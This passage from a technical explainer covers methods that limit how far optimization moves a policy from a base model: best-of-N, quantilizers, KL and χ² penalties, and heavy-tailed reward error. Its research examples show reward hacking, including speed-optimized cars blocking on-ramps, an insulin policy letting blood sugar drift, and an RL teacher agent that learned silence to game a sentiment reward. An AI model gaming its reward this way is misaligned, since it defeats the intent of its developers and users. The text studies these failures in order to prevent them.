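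The cap M also multiplies imitation error. If the total variation distance between the base policy and the demonstrator is t, an event with probability p under the demonstrator has probability at most p + t under the base policy, and the limit on its probability after optimization becomes M(p + t). With M = 16, p = 0.001 and t = 0.002, the limit is 16 × 0.003, or 4.8%. Even if the demonstrator never causes an event, its probability after optimization can reach 3.2%.

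### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N sampling keeps the highest-scoring of N answers from the base model, which limits how far optimization can move from that model and requires no further training. If each answer independently has probability p of being harmful, the probability of returning a harmful answer is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N, the probability that at least one of the N is harmful. This is never more than Np.

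| N | Chance that at least one answer is harmful, for p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

If the learned reward ranks the harmful answer above all others, the table gives the actual frequency of harm. When N is very large, best-of-N is ordinary optimization of the learned reward over everything the base model might write.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-N returns y with probability

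F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

This difference is the product of π₀(y), which equals F(y) − F⁻(y), and a sum of N terms that are each at most 1. The N-fold cap therefore applies to every answer.

Many papers had used log N − (N−1)/N as the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model. Beirami and colleagues also show that this formula is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, for example, the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

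For N = 16, the formula gives 1.84. A KL divergence limit of 1.84 alone would allow a policy to take the harmful action with a probability of up to 36%. The cap on the ratio lowers this maximum to 1.6%, so it limits rare events much more tightly.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how much true reward best-of-N can gain when the learned reward is imperfect. Its bound on how far a selection method can fall short of a better policy π* depends on two quantities. The first is ε², the learned reward's mean squared error on answers from the base model π₀. The second is C, the coverage of π*, which is the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over answers drawn from π*. In the worst case, every selection method can fall short of π* by at least ¼√(Cε²), and best-of-N can fall short by more. On grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy first rose with N and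 then fell. The paper proposes an alternative that penalizes answers for becoming much more common than in the base model, and proves that its performance no longer declines as N grows.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly beat this alternative in practice, either giving better answers or needing fewer samples. They measure success by how often the chosen answer is better than one from the base model, and reward error by how often the learned reward misranks pairs of the base model's answers. Under these measures, best-of-N with the right N is optimal. It still fails when N is too large, so they also propose a regularized version that avoids this failure. A developer can't tell from the learned reward alone that N is too large, because the winning score keeps rising as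 N grows.

### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which sets the cap directly. A quantilizer ranks actions by learned reward and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the base policy's total probability. It chooses among them in the same proportions as the base policy. With q = 0.1, it picks at random from the top 10%. Each action it keeps becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, and it never takes the others. At q = 1 a quantilizer imitates the base policy, and as q approaches zero it becomes an optimizer.

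No other policy with the same cap earns a higher learned reward, because the quantilizer gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows. Exceeding the cap for even one action weakens the guarantee, since that action might cause all the unknown harm.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true reward into an explicit part that the system can compute and a hidden part that the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and lowers the demonstrator's average reward by k points, it lowers the quantilizer's average reward by at most k/q points.

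The guarantee can fail if the hidden part is sometimes positive. Suppose half of the demonstrator's actions have a hidden value of +1,000 and the other half −1,000, so the average is zero. A quantilizer with q = ½ might keep only the half worth −1,000. If the hidden value never exceeds c, the guarantee worsens by c(1−q)/q, which is 1,000 points here. If the hidden value has no upper limit, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

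Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed explicit rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an optimizer learned to fall over. Quantilizers had a higher true reward than the optimizer in all three games, but only the hopping robot's quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, including in the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. The theory assumes exact access to the demonstrator's distribution, but Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on the highest-scoring demonstrations.

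The cap also has to apply to a whole run. An agent that applies a quantilizer with q = ½ separately at each of 10 steps can make a particular sequence of actions 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as it is under the demonstrator. Over 100 steps, the factor is about 10³⁰.

### A penalty on KL divergence

Developers of language models more often limit optimization with a penalty. They train the policy to maximize

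E_π[r̂] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where r̂ is the learned reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form. Define

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r̂(y) = β log Z + β log[π_β(y)/π₀(y)]. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π_β)

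The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β is the optimum. This policy reweights the base policy's answers exponentially by their learned reward.

In the running example, the harmful action has a learned reward of 1 and every other action 0. The optimum then takes the harmful action with probability 0.001·e^(1/β) / (0.999 + 0.001·e^(1/β)).

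| β | Chance of the harmful action | Expected harm | KL divergence from the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.73% | 0.73 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 13 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 96 | 6.4 |

If the learned reward spans a range of B points, the penalty keeps any answer from becoming more than e^(B/β) times as likely as under the base policy. This cap grows exponentially with 1/β and, for B = 1, rises from 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The harmful action's rarity under the base policy therefore gives little protection against it. Its probability reaches one half at β ≈ 0.14 if the base policy takes it once in 1,000 choices, and at β ≈ 0.07 if once in a million.

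Soft best-of-n sampling combines the two approaches. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the distribution of the picked answer approaches π_β as n grows. The n-fold cap still applies because the answer is one of n draws.

### Rewards with extreme errors

The cap e^(B/β) is useless if the learned reward has no practical upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study this case by writing the learned reward as true utility plus an error. The outcome depends on how quickly very large values become rare under the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

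When the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Raising the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t adds about c to the average. The KL divergence is then roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much likelier those rewards have become. For heavy tails, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

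For example, suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Each row of the table adds at least about 10 points of learned reward.

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0003 |

If the probability were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would approach 10 as t grows, so the trick would not work.

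Because the policy behaves almost like the base policy, it has almost the same true utility, provided that this utility is not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although on average the policy merely fails to improve on the base policy. If the utility is bounded with range R, the policy's expected utility is at most R·√(KL/2) below the base policy's.

The same problem affects quantilizers, since keeping the top fraction q means keeping every action that scores above a threshold. If the error in the score is independent of true utility and has a much heavier tail, almost every very high score comes from a large error. As the threshold rises, the average true utility of the chosen actions falls back to the base policy's average.

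If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, the average utility of π_β grows without limit as β falls toward zero, provided utility has no upper limit. Independence is doubtful in practice, and Kwa and colleagues show that weaker assumptions may not be enough. In their example, the error averages zero at every level of utility but varies only for mediocre answers, so very high scores come from mediocre answers with large positive errors. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline.

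In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 texts by a chat model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that would let a policy gain much reward at a low KL divergence. A policy that produced the search's highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The measurements concern the whole reward rather than its error, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

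A developer can remove heavy tails by capping the reward, but this can introduce a new error. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a stock-trading program with a capped reward would treat a large loss the same as a ruinous one.

### Correlated proxies and the χ² penalty

A different penalty is much less tolerant of rare behavior that becomes common. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure how often a policy visits each state-action pair, and write μ_π and μ₀ for the frequencies under the optimized and base policies. The χ² divergence is the average ratio of the two frequencies on the optimized policy's own visits, minus 1:

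χ² = E_{μ_π}[μ_π/μ₀] − 1

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence is 0.0003, but χ² is about 100 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a learned or hand-written reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward across the states and actions the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimizing a policy for the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. In their traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the base policy is human driving. Speed correlates with short commutes when people drive normally, but self-driving cars optimized for speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

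Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the base policy's visits, and call them z (true) and ẑ (proxy). The theorem is

E_π[z] ≥ (1/ρ) · {E_π[ẑ] − √[(1−ρ²) · χ²]}

The proof splits the proxy into ẑ = ρz + √(1−ρ²)·w, where w is uncorrelated with the true reward and has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base policy's visits. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the policy π can change the average of w by at most √χ². The rest of the proxy's gain must come from z.

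In the harmful-action example, the learned reward has a correlation of −1 with the true reward, so it is not a proxy. Suppose instead that half of the harmless actions are good, worth +10 points, and half are poor, worth −10. The learned reward matches the true reward on these but gives the harmful action +11 instead of −100. The correlation is now 0.94.

An unrestricted optimizer still always chooses the harmful action. Its policy has a χ² of 999, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 105 points, while the actual loss is 99.9. For a policy that always chooses a good action, χ² is only about 1, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 7.4 points, while the actual gain is 10.1. Maximizing the theorem's lower bound leads to the good actions, even though the harmful one has the highest learned reward.

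The theorem's penalty depends on the states a policy reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of insulin treatment, optimizing a proxy that counts the cost of insulin led to a policy that gave slightly less of it each time. Its actions looked much like the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost every penalty based only on action probabilities fails to guarantee a similar bound in general. But the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes a single answer.

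In the experiments, a discriminator network like GAIL's estimated the χ² divergence. The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
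| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Optimizing without a penalty produced a worse policy than the base policy in every task. The χ² penalty always improved on the base policy, but for the language model its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the variation between runs. Each result uses the penalty strength that worked best, which a developer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess. The strength suggested by the theorem depends on ρ, which the developer also doesn't know.

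Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. They find this worst case exactly, which gives a tighter bound:

E_π[z] ≥ ρ · E_π[ẑ] − √(1−ρ²) · √(χ² − E_π[ẑ]²)

The subtraction under the last root removes the part of the policy's movement that the proxy's gain accounts for. In the example, the guaranteed gain from the good actions rises from 7.4 to 9.6 points, and the limit on the loss from the harmful action falls to 99.9, which is the actual loss. If the policy visits a state-action pair that the base policy never visits, the worst-case loss has no limit.

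Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in five environments, and performed more steadily when the correlation varied. The advantage in worst-case reward is expected, since their method optimizes it directly. They also describe a version for true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which shows the developer which features would do the most damage.

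### When the base policy only imitates the demonstrator

A policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitator but a large one from the demonstrator. An imitator that crashes on 0.1% of trips can have a low log loss even if the demonstrator never crashes. A policy that copies this imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator. An optimizer can also make the crashes more common while staying within a limit on KL divergence from the imitator. Making an event with probability p certain requires a divergence of only log(1/p), so a limit of 10 nats lets the optimizer always do something that the imitator does once in 22,000 runs.

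*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* argues that a very careful imitator would be especially easy to exploit in this way. The imitator in its main theorem considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For each model, there is a slightly longer program that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues the learned reward. Both programs fit any data recorded before the event equally well. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the imitator must give the longer program at least about a billionth of the weight of the original. The optimizer can therefore switch to the reward-seeking behavior with a KL divergence of only about 21 nats, no matter how safe the demonstrator was or how much data the imitator had.

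The theorem concerns an idealized imitator that nobody can build, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. A copy of Mixtral wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side. The agent was rewarded for how positive the student's replies were, as rated by another model. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 per conversation.

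With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. Each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point, and the agent's silence allowed many such replies. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used little of the remaining budget. With a budget of 10, the agent did the same less consistently. A language model that compared the conversations preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the budget-10 agent 85% of the time and to the budget-20 agent 89% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make silence less frequent, so a small divergence per token does little to rule out this behavior.

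The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. If they are right, the agent's divergence from human behavior exceeded 10 even when its divergence from Mixtral did not. The experiment supports the idea that simple, inhuman behavior can diverge little from an imitator. It does not show an agent waiting for an unprecedented event, and the behavior it produced was rude rather than dangerous.

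The proposed remedy is to use Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator as the base policy. As long as its top set contains the true model, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action on its own. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger ratio, so any policy diverges at least as much from the cautious imitator as from the demonstrator, and limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the demonstrator. The same reasoning applies to a cap on the ratio. With a cap of M = 16, an action that the demonstrator takes 0.1% of the time has a probability of at most 1.6% under the optimized policy, with no additional term for imitation error.

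The drawback is that there may be no policy close enough to the cautious imitator, in which case the agent must stop or ask a person for help. The remedy is also untested, because no one yet knows how to approximate this imitator well for large models.

### What a tighter limit costs

A tighter cap reduces the possible harm but also the possible improvement over the demonstrator. Suppose the explicit value of the base policy's actions is spread evenly from 0 to 10 points, and its hidden harms average 0.1 points per choice. A quantilizer then averages an explicit value of 10 − 5q and a hidden harm of at most 0.1/q.

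| q | Explicit value | Limit on hidden harm | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5.0 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 0.14 | 9.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 10 | −0.05 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 100 | −90 |

The best guarantee is at q ≈ 0.14. If imitation error triples the hidden harm, the best q rises to about 0.24 and the guaranteed total falls to about 7.6. Choosing q requires an estimate of the hidden harm, which by definition the designer did not specify. *When to use quantilization* adds that imitation gives the best guarantee for many explicit rewards, because moving away from the demonstrator improves the guarantee only if fairly common actions are substantially better than average.

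The cap applies equally to disasters and breakthroughs. If the base model writes a correct proof once in a million attempts, best-of-16 finds one at most once in 62,500. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* therefore aims for non-catastrophic performance decently above human level, and acknowledges that KL penalties could limit how capable a system becomes.

Developers can optimize further by training the base model on its own best answers, as the developers of Llama 2 did, and then selecting again, but the caps from each round multiply. With N = 16, two rounds allow any answer to become up to 256 times as likely. Three rounds allow up to 4,096 times, which no longer limits an action that the demonstrator takes once in 1,000 choices.
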